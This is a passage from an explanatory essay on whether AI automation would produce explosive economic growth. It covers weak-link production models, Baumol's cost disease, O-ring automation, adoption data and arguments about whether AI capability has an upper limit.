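| Software (2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely good cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth. That result assumes the displaced desk workers stay idle. Output would rise further if they moved into the remaining jobs, as Binder expects. In the bottom row, the same degree of automation multiplies output by less than four at one value of σ and by thousands at another.

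The case for a low σ rests partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that tasks must be harder to substitute for each other than that, because the studies also pick up firms that switch a task from people to machines. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The formula predicts this when σ is below 1, and it is probably the best evidence for weak links. But those computers could do only certain tasks, and the share going to an AI that kept taking on new ones could grow.

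In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, future growth depends on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the historical pace for American business as a whole, annual growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Some of the inputs are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. They mark the paper as preliminary.

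The last tasks may also take much longer to automate than the earlier ones. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which the data it produces is used to automate tasks. Even when the model eventually leads to full automation, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. As a simple illustration, people might do 20% of tasks after ten years, 10% after twenty and 5% after forty. Growth wouldn't necessarily stay low, because in the same model it still becomes explosive once capital can accumulate.

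### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that live music kept getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. A string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Orchestras still have to pay enough to keep musicians from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, and it affects any service whose productivity grows slowly.

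The last column of the intelligence table shows the same pattern, with intelligence's share of income dropping from 50% to 1% as it becomes a hundred times as abundant. Nearly all income goes to the physical work that did not improve, and the economy's growth then depends on how fast that work improves. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where machines never learn to do 5% of tasks, and suggest candidates such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

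Even with cost disease, people in this economy could be many times richer than today and could afford more teachers and electricians at higher prices. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) agrees with Cunningham that output could still rise massively if law or taste kept large parts of the economy unautomated. But the review considers high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted. If AI automates nearly everything, it rates the chances of explosive growth this century as about even.

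### Why the last human task can gain value

In 1986 a faulty rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Economists use the name for products that fail if any one step goes wrong. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to jobs. They multiply the qualities of all the tasks together, and let a worker whose tasks machines have partly taken over spend the freed time on the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, writes out the formula. If machines do k of n tasks at quality θ, and the worker has h hours and a productivity of a, then

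output = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

In a simple example, a worker has ten hours to spend on a product with ten tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 1 to its quality. At first the worker spends one hour on each task, so each has a quality of 1. When machines take over nine tasks, the worker spends all ten hours on the last one, which reaches a quality of 10. The right-hand column shows how good a machine has to be at one more task before giving it that task raises output.

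| Tasks already automated | Quality of each human task | Machine quality needed for the next task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

A machine can usefully take over the first of ten tasks even if it does it much worse than the worker did, because the worker then does the other nine better. But automating the last task requires a machine ten times as good as the worker was at the start. If machines are only three times as good, the firm automates nine tasks and keeps the worker on the tenth. Output is then 3.3 times what it would be if a machine did that task too, so the worker can ask for a large raise.

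The numbers are too large because multiplying ten qualities makes output too sensitive to time. Doubling the worker's hours on all ten tasks would raise output 1,024-fold. Some tasks, such as plugging in a cable, also don't improve with extra time. The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size, and it explains why Gans and Goldfarb object to forecasts that add up the share of each job's tasks that AI can do. Automating one task changes the value of the others, so these sums overstate how many people lose their jobs.

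Employers most want to automate the last task left to a worker, because doing so removes the wage bill. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mainly driving, than about management consultants, who combine research, presentations and dealing with clients. Higher productivity can also eliminate jobs while people still do some of the tasks. If ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten, nine lose their jobs unless customers buy more calculators. One reader of Imas's essay warned that workers become steadily more valuable until a machine takes their last task, and then lose that value all at once. Rising wages in a partly automated job are therefore poor evidence that the job is safe.

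### "AI as normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a very capable AI would spread slowly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish inventing a method from using it, and they stress that organisations also have to rearrange their work around it.

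Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The big gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work, which required new buildings, new training and new managers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a sepsis prediction tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

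Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to test scores and look instead at which AI systems organisations use, and how much. GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The systems they examined for predicting crime, insurance risk or child abuse mostly used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI improves, people will spend more of their working time instructing, monitoring and checking it, much as factory workers came to mind machines.

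This explains well why AI has spread unevenly, but it is less clear that it applies to AGI. Unlike an electric motor, an AGI could redesign the factory, write the software and train the staff. A new company could also organise itself around AI from the start, with no old habits to overcome. An AGI still could not grant itself a building permit or accept legal responsibility for a collapsed roof. Cunningham expects that if AI were so productive, people would have an overwhelming incentive to get around rules that held it back.

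Recent adoption figures fit either view. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both from August 2026, document a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months in the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. That would be quick compared with the spread of electricity, but a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails counts as much as one whose operations depend on it.

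### More code without as many more products

Software should be the easiest place for AI to raise output, since it requires no robots. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests from 802 developers had reached 2.09 times its baseline. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, range from spelling fixes to major features and usually need review, so doubling their number need not double the amount of useful software.

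The business school MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Weak links could explain the gap. If σ is 0.5 and coding was originally about 36% of the work, 2.8 times as much coding raises releases by 30%, and unlimited coding would raise them by only 56%. This calculation is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of a range.

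The gap may also have more temporary causes. Better AI may speed up reviewing and testing, and a team that writes code faster this year may release more next year. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI does several neighbouring steps in a row without a person in between. Gains from better AI are non-linear in this model, so a slightly better system could do little for the finished product until it can also handle the step that connects two it already does, and then the benefit might arrive suddenly. The lack of extra downloads is harder to explain as temporary, because people have limited time to try new programs.

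Tests of job tasks can overstate how close AI is to automating jobs. OpenAI built GDPval with hundreds of professionals to measure how well AI does realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the test's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The essay attributes this gap to the test's format, because a test that researchers can run quickly and often needs tidy tasks with clear endings, and most jobs involve a lot of messier work.

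In the essay, a researcher at Epoch AI instead tried using AI for three tasks from his own job. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its figures were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of a finished article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes. He spent less than an hour on each task in February 2026, and better systems have come out since, so these failures are already old evidence. His broader argument, that automating one part of a job makes another part the bottleneck, is less dated. Once AI can prepare questions for a podcast, for example, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people who say a job is "just" one task will expect automation too soon, although he thinks AI will eventually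 overcome the last bottlenecks.

### Whether the bottlenecks would last

A bottleneck limits output only while AI can't do the scarce task or supply the scarce input. In the two-sector example, building enough robots to double physical output raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. Kording and Marinescu are right that robots have become cheaper far more slowly than computing, but if Binder is right that those robots mainly lacked a good controller, an AGI would make them much more useful even if their price never fell again. The simulations leave this out because they also hold the productivity of each unit of physical equipment fixed. AI that designed a better robot or a faster way to pour concrete would raise the ceiling too.

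Bottlenecks also give companies a reason to remove them. As everything else gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks take up more of the budget, so the reward for automating them grows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for having a single pool of ideas that improves all tasks in set proportions. A construction company would instead aim its research at whatever was delaying construction. He also suggests counting AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would ease the shortage of people directly. He hasn't built this model, and admits that proposing extensions is much easier than working them out. A large reward also doesn't guarantee success. Strawberry picking, for example, has been hard to automate.

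Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had removed the vast majority of weak links, but expects their removal to take a long time. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of his reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI can do the last few tasks, which can't be determined from a production function.

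Economic growth alone would be slow to show who is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last tasks look the same for the next 75 years. The difference should appear sooner in prices and employment in physical industries. Suppose AI makes legal advice and software almost free. If saturation is right, displaced office workers should move into the building trades, and the labour cost of a house should rise relative to that of a legal contract. Companies should instead build more houses with fewer people on site if human-level AI does automate construction, and each house should cost less to build.

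The share of income that goes to computers and robots would be another useful sign. If weak links limit automation, that share should fall as the machines become more plentiful, unless they keep taking over new tasks. If it rose for many years while computing kept getting cheaper, machines would be taking over the tasks that had been bottlenecks. New companies could help test Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. If companies built around AI, with no old routines to change, quickly manage without most human workers and established companies don't, slow reorganisation is the main obstacle. If the new companies end up hiring just as many people, the AI probably still can't do the work.

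## The case that no limit to AI capability is known

How long bottlenecks last depends partly on how good AI can become. If AI stalled just short of a competent electrician's judgement, people might always have to do the last unautomated tasks. The careful version of the no-limit claim is that nobody has identified a level at or near human ability where AI must stop, so nobody should plan as if one existed. This is consistent with physical limits, and with a lower limit that nobody has found yet.

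### The Asilomar principle

In 2017 a group of AI researchers and others drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines. One of them, "capability caution", is that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The only reason given is that there is no consensus.

Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, interviewed researchers about the principle for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Conn takes it to mean that, until there is concrete evidence, it is safer to assume AI has no upper limits. But assuming there are no limits is also a strong assumption, so the principle as written rules it out too.

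The researchers broadly agreed with the principle, and none of them defended a limit. But most of their reasons had little to do with how capable AI can get. Stefano Ermon of Stanford said that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, so it is better to play it safe. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared AI safety to cryptography, where the default is to prepare for the worst case, and said that if AI turned out weaker than expected "we will still be in great shape". Guruduth Banavar of IBM didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be. He also argued more directly that intelligence is the ability to process information, predict the future and adapt to it, and that machines could plausibly do all of this. His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what people and AI could do together, but she was not describing AI alone.

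Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed that scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions, but the principle bothered him because he thought it implied superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists programming AI to kill people.

Yampolskiy's argument works when preparing for the worst does little harm if the worst doesn't happen. A country that stopped training electricians and teachers because it expected AI to replace them would have too few of both if it was wrong. When governments plan for jobs, the argument is a reason not to assume either that AI capability has a limit or that it doesn't.

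### Why AI might not stop at human level

One argument is that biological constraints limited how intelligent humans could evolve to be. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (*Physica Scripta*, 2017) lists several likely constraints. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and the brain's need for energy limits how many cells it can have. Neurons send signals slowly and somewhat unreliably, and as brains get bigger, wiring takes up more of the space. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the human level.

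Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Evolution never produced steel bones or wheels, because no series of small useful changes leads to them, but engineers use both steel and wheels. So the lack of an animal smarter than humans is poor evidence that nobody could design a smarter machine. The argument doesn't show how much smarter a machine could be. Sotala accepts that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, and expects them to diminish sharply at some point.

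Chollet, an AI researcher, had objected that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems have no pattern at all, and the real world does. He gives the example of a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

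(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule soon learns the bias of almost any coin, and it loses very little if the coin is fair. But it learns only frequencies, so if the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, it settles on one-third, while a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world with patterns, and there is no reason to think that people have the most general one.

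Yudkowsky's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it became far better than any person, although people had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. However, unlike work on a building site or in a classroom, Go can be simulated perfectly on a computer, and every game has a clear winner.

One good reason to think human level might matter is that AI systems learn mostly from what people have written. Genewein and colleagues discuss the *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis that such systems can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw observation. They imagine a modern system trained on as much text as today's systems, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it would arrive at general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, a single AI might stall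 at about human level, though it would still be faster than a person. Nobody can run this test as described, because people before Newton didn't write nearly enough. The barrier would also apply only to this way of learning, and systems that learn by acting in the world might get past it.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over brains, and all six grow as computers improve. The last column of the table gives a reason each might help less than it seems to.

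| Advantage | What it allows | Possible weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Reading doesn't supply facts that nobody has observed |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Returns may diminish |
| Memory | Keeping far more in mind than a person can | Current systems handle very long contexts poorly |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | Somebody has to build the better computer |
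| Exact copying | Starting, pausing and restoring any number of copies, with their memories | Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes |
| Sharing experience | Passing on what one copy learns to all the others | Watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to decide |

Each improvement in hardware helps AI more than it helps people, who can use faster computers but can't speed up their own brains. But most of these advantages increase the amount of thinking, which may not improve its quality.

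Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If 20 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This gain requires copies that fail for different reasons and a way to recognise the right answer. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, but it's much harder to tell which of 20 lesson plans will help a child most over the next five years.

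The physical differences don't all favour machines. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy than digital computation. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, compact ideas about the world because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data may not need to form such ideas, though training on human writing seems to supply some of them.

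Genewein and colleagues' judgement that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence is also limited in scope. It covers groups of AI systems and leaves open whether a single system would level off. This hardly matters for many industries, such as housebuilding, where a company needs many competent electricians more than one brilliant one.

### Whether the best experts are near the limit

Lawrence has also argued that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because the future is so hard to predict. Small errors grow with the length of the forecast. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, halving the error in today's measurements would make the forecast useful for only one more day, and ten more days would require measurements about 1,000 times as precise (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Past some point, extra intelligence would therefore help little.

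Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. Much of his evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. Sotala reports in a 2016 preprint that the best participants, known as superforecasters, usually had no special knowledge of the subject but outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had classified information.

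The contest used Brier scores, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives a probability of p to what actually happens scores

2(1 − p)²

so a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5. In the first year superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. These are the scores of someone who always gives the right answer a probability of about 65% and 57% respectively. In the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to about 81%, although easier questions could explain part of the improvement. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

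Many of the superforecasters' gains came from patiently considering more of the ways an event could happen. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that when people imagine how a situation will unfold, they track only about three causes and six steps. Klein suspects working memory is the reason. Computer models already use thousands of variables, so an AI that could choose the right ones might forecast much better than any person.

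This is plausible, but superforecasters are people. Their scores show that it is possible to do better than an ordinary forecaster, but it is an extrapolation to say that anything could do better than the best superforecasters. The same preprint describes a much longer study by Philip Tetlock, in which experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. That task may be impossible to do well, or it may be like weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory.

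Sotala also uses a study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 3% of the highest quarter later got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. In a separate group with ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% later earned patents, compared with about 1% of the general population. These figures are compatible with Kording and Marinescu's observation that people with very high IQs aren't proportionately more successful, because success can keep rising with IQ, but by smaller amounts. Some of the difference may also come from better schools and more encouragement.

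The need for feedback is a more serious problem for the argument. According to Sotala, experts improve by finding out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and grain inspectors get good feedback and become skilled, while clinical psychologists and people who select job applicants often don't. Sotala also cites the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who lists teachers and electricians among the workers whose performance has no objective measure. Fields with clear measures are the easiest for AI to master, so superhuman results in Go or mathematics are weaker evidence that AI could master teaching than that it could master grading grain.

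Sotala became more cautious between the two versions. In the preprint, Sotala concludes that limits to prediction hardly restrict what AI could do, and that AI might take over within days or weeks. In the revised manuscript, Sotala drops both claims from the conclusion and says that AI has a reasonable chance of substantially outperforming people in many domains.

### Limits that AI has already passed

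People have named things computers will never do for as long as computers have existed, and they have often been wrong. Turing (1950) listed such claims in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The table shows how eight of them have fared.

| A machine could never... | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Use words properly | Failed: AI systems write fluently on most subjects |
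| Make mistakes | Failed: they often do |
| Do something really new | Failed on an ordinary reading: they have found new proofs and faster ways to multiply matrices |
| Behave in as many different ways as a person | Largely failed for work on a computer, but not for physical work |
| Learn from experience | Partly failed: they learn in training but are weak at learning continually |
| Be kind | Not tested: kind words don't settle it |
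| Fall in love | Not tested |
| Enjoy strawberries and cream | Not tested: Turing thought it would be idiotic to try |

Turing thought people believed that machines could never do certain things because the machines they had seen were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. He attributed the lack of variety in those machines' behaviour to their small memories, which later engineers enlarged. The claims that remain untested are mostly about feelings, and nobody agrees on how to test a machine for those. Whether a machine has feelings matters little for farming, but it may matter for teaching if children need to believe that their teacher cares about them.

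The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a more detailed case for limits in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought programmers could make only partial progress on complex games such as chess and Go, and none on translating ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns. Computers now do all of these things well, but his reasoning has held up better than his predictions. Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules, so programmers couldn't reproduce it by writing rules down. Programs built from hand-written rules did struggle with language and vision, but he was wrong to extend this limit to all digital computers, because the systems that eventually succeeded learned from examples.

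He also argued that intelligence depends on having a body. This turned out to be wrong for translation, which systems can learn from text alone. It is still an open question for bricklaying and other skilled manual work, where no machine yet matches a good worker across the whole job.

The record may be a biased sample, since people enjoy retelling predictions that failed and rarely mention limits that still hold. Turing's list is less open to this objection because he wrote it before anyone knew which claims would fail, though he chose claims he thought were weak. The coin rule from Yudkowsky's reply shows roughly how much the choice of sample matters. With five failed claims and no successful ones, it gives an 86% chance (6/7) that the next claimed limit also fails. If the three untested claims count as limits that have held, the chance drops to 60% (6/10). Both figures are probably too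 high, because the easiest limits tend to fall first.

The record of failed predictions is better evidence that people misjudge the limits of machines than that machines have no limits. Confident experts have repeatedly been wrong about what machines could never do, as the economists in Susskind's example were about medical diagnosis. A new claim that AI will never do something therefore needs an argument beyond the fact that AI can't do it yet.

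### Growth in effective compute

The last argument is that the resources used to build AI are still growing quickly. *Effective compute* combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently programs use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The factor of 1.5 is the yearly improvement in how much computing a dollar buys, and the factor of 2.5 is the yearly growth in spending on hardware. Multiplied together, they give about 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The factor of 3 is the yearly improvement in algorithms. For example, researchers need about a third as much computing each year as the year before to match the accuracy that AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition program, reached in 2012.

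Genewein and colleagues round the total down to tenfold growth a year. Over ten years, that would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For every copy of an AI system running today, there would be enough compute to run more copies than there are people. They stress that each factor is uncertain. By some estimates, algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would roughly double the total.

Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. If companies spent $100 billion this year and raised that 2.5-fold every year, in ten years they would be spending about $950 trillion a year, several times what the world now produces. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, reaching about 1,800 times its starting level after five years instead of 100,000 times.

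The algorithm factor has a different weakness. It measures how little compute researchers need to reach a level of capability that AI has already reached, and methods that reduce that compute may not help AI reach a higher level.

Ability also may not grow in proportion to compute. Suppose an AI gains ten points on a skill scale each time its effective compute grows tenfold. It would gain ten points a year at the full growth rate of tenfold a year, and about six and a half at 4.5-fold growth. If ability instead grew in proportion to effective compute, the AI would become ten times as capable every year at the full rate. Genewein and colleagues consider both patterns possible, as well as anything in between.

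Progress may also get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional pace takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI could do the research, and the number of AI researchers grew tenfold each year, there would be 18 times as many in about 15 months. They would still have to wait for experiments, and the calculation assumes that AI can already replace a human researcher.

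### How much it means that nobody has found a limit

Failing to find something is only good evidence that it isn't there if the search was likely to find it. Let p be the probability, before looking, that there is a ceiling near human level for some kind of work, and let d be the chance that researchers would have found it by now if it existed. If they haven't found one, the probability falls to

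p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

Suppose the probability that AI capability has a ceiling starts at 50%. If a search with a 20% chance of finding an existing ceiling finds none, the probability falls to 44%. If the search had a 90% chance of finding it, the probability falls to 9%.

Go programs have far surpassed the best human players, so there was no ceiling at human level in Go. Researchers have hardly begun to look for such a ceiling in long jobs, such as running a building site for a year or teaching the same class from September to June. AI would have to get close to human level at these jobs before anyone could find a ceiling there, and each attempt takes months to produce results.

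The claim that no limit to AI capability is known still holds, because it doesn't take the lack of a known limit as proof that none exists. Anyone who predicts a ceiling near human level needs a specific reason, such as the abstraction barrier, and evidence that it applies to the work in question. But a school system or a building firm can't assume that AI will reach the level it needs just because no ceiling is known.

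## The case that AI capability is bounded

Some limits on AI have been proved mathematically or follow from well-tested physics. Other proposed limits are conjectures about how intelligence grows or what today's methods can learn. Either kind would keep people in a job only if it prevented machines from doing that job as well as people already do. A limit above human level could still matter for forecasts in which superintelligence invents cheap robots or production doubles every year.

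### The highest possible intelligence score

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that has a maximum. An agent's score is its average performance over every task that a computer program could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every such task μ. V(π, μ) is the agent π's expected reward on the task, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the task, and each extra bit halves the task's weight.

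Suppose there were only three tasks, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so that their weights were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that did the simplest task perfectly and failed at the others would score 0.5. An agent that earned half the reward on all three would score about 0.44, and a perfect agent would score 0.875. Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the score still lies between 0 and 1 when it includes every computable task, and that a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score.

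AIXI starts by treating every computable description of the world as possible, and gives simpler descriptions a higher probability. It updates those probabilities as it makes observations, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all descriptions. Nobody could build it, because choosing its actions would require working out what every possible program does, including programs that never finish running. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

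The maximum therefore exists, but it is little help in predicting what real systems will do. Nobody can calculate exactly how far below it people are, or the best buildable machine would be. The score is also an average, and a more specialised system can beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. The weights given to tasks have little to do with the economic value of the work. A task whose program is 100 bits longer than another's counts for about 10³⁰ times less, so an agent could in principle come extremely close to the maximum and still be unable to wire a house. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide instructions for building a modern engine.

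AIXI sets one bound that matters in practice. On average over all computable worlds, no system can learn from less data than AIXI does, and even AIXI needs data. For example, it would need observations of a farm to determine where the soil was waterlogged.

### Tasks with a best possible player

Hutter uses games to show how intelligence could have a ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player never loses, and extra intelligence would not improve on that. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by brute force is impractical. Chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

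How dramatic progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose perfect play scores 1, and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Their scores are levelling off. But measuring strength as 1/(1 − score) gives the same programs 10, 100 and 1,000, so they appear to be improving explosively. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, though he adds that in a winner-takes-all contest, a tiny advantage may decide the outcome.

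Many jobs are more like tic-tac-toe than chess, in that people can already do them about as well as possible. If an electrician wires a house safely and to the plan, a machine couldn't do it much better, but it could still replace the electrician if it cost less. Hutter doubts that people are anywhere near the upper limit of general capability, but he can't rule it out.

### What physics and logic rule out

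Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that even a superintelligence would face. The last column of the table shows how these limits apply to the three test industries.

| Limit | What it rules out | Effect on farming, building and teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental physics | Signals faster than light; erasing information without using energy | A robot's controller can't be too far away |
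| Real time | Learning the result of an experiment before it ends, unless a good enough simulation exists | Crops, concrete and children take time |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter, and instant construction of any of them | Houses still need materials, energy and time |
| Observation and control | Perfect knowledge of the world, and so perfect prediction | Nobody fully knows what lies under a site or what a pupil is thinking |
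| Complexity | Quick, exact answers to some large problems | Perfect schedules may be out of reach |
| Logic | A program that correctly answers every question about every program | Almost none |

All six also apply to people, who still farm, build and teach. For example, the speed of light means a signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 3,000 kilometres away and back. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so a robot controlled from that distance could still react faster than a bricklayer.

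The limits on time and physical manipulation matter more for growth. A plant breeder testing a new wheat variety over five harvests has to wait for all five, unless someone can simulate wheat, soil and weather accurately enough. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. An AI could run the farm or building site without human workers and still be unable to double output every few months. These limits therefore count against some of the faster forecasts of economic growth, but not against the claim that machines would do the work.

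### How much thinking 20 watts allows

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must use at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is the Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, which is a warm room, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. A computer at the Landauer limit could use the same power to make

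20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

By Restrepo's figures, the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even if each operation meant erasing 100 bits, a 20-watt computer running at the limit could perform 70 to 7,000 times as many operations as a brain. The limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that never erased any could in principle avoid it.

Present hardware is far less efficient than this. A leading AI chip of 2022 used about 700 watts to do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is over two million times the minimum energy for erasing 100 bits per operation. Ten such chips would match the low estimate for the brain and use 7 kilowatts, which would cost 70 cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Matching the high estimate would take 1,000 chips and cost $70 an hour, more than twice the $30 wage in Binder's example. Energy could therefore make an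 artificial bricklayer too expensive for a while, but because of inefficient chips rather than a law of physics.

### Worst cases and chaos

A truck delivering to 20 building sites can visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all. A faster method, which reuses the answers for shorter routes, needs only about 400 million steps and takes less than a second. But with 60 sites, this method needs about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would take more than 130,000 years at the same speed.

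Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large problem of this sort quickly, though nobody has proved it. A stronger version of this belief is called the exponential time hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of it produced by AI systems, but even a correct refutation would not show that the problems are easy.

The belief, even if true, concerns only exact answers in the worst case. A dispatcher needs a good route for today's deliveries, and software can often find one by starting with a reasonable route and improving it. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that approximate methods have limits too, so some classes of problem would be too hard even for a superhuman AI. Those problems would also be too hard for the human dispatcher.

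Chaos also limits some tasks more than others. It can make long-range forecasts useless, as with the weather, but much practical work depends on correcting errors and needs very little forecasting. Nobody can say exactly where a broom balanced on a fingertip will fall, but a child can learn to keep it upright by moving the finger whenever it tips. A tractor can steer by checking its position many times a second. A teacher can't predict what a pupil will be doing in ten years, but can see that the pupil has misunderstood fractions and try another explanation.

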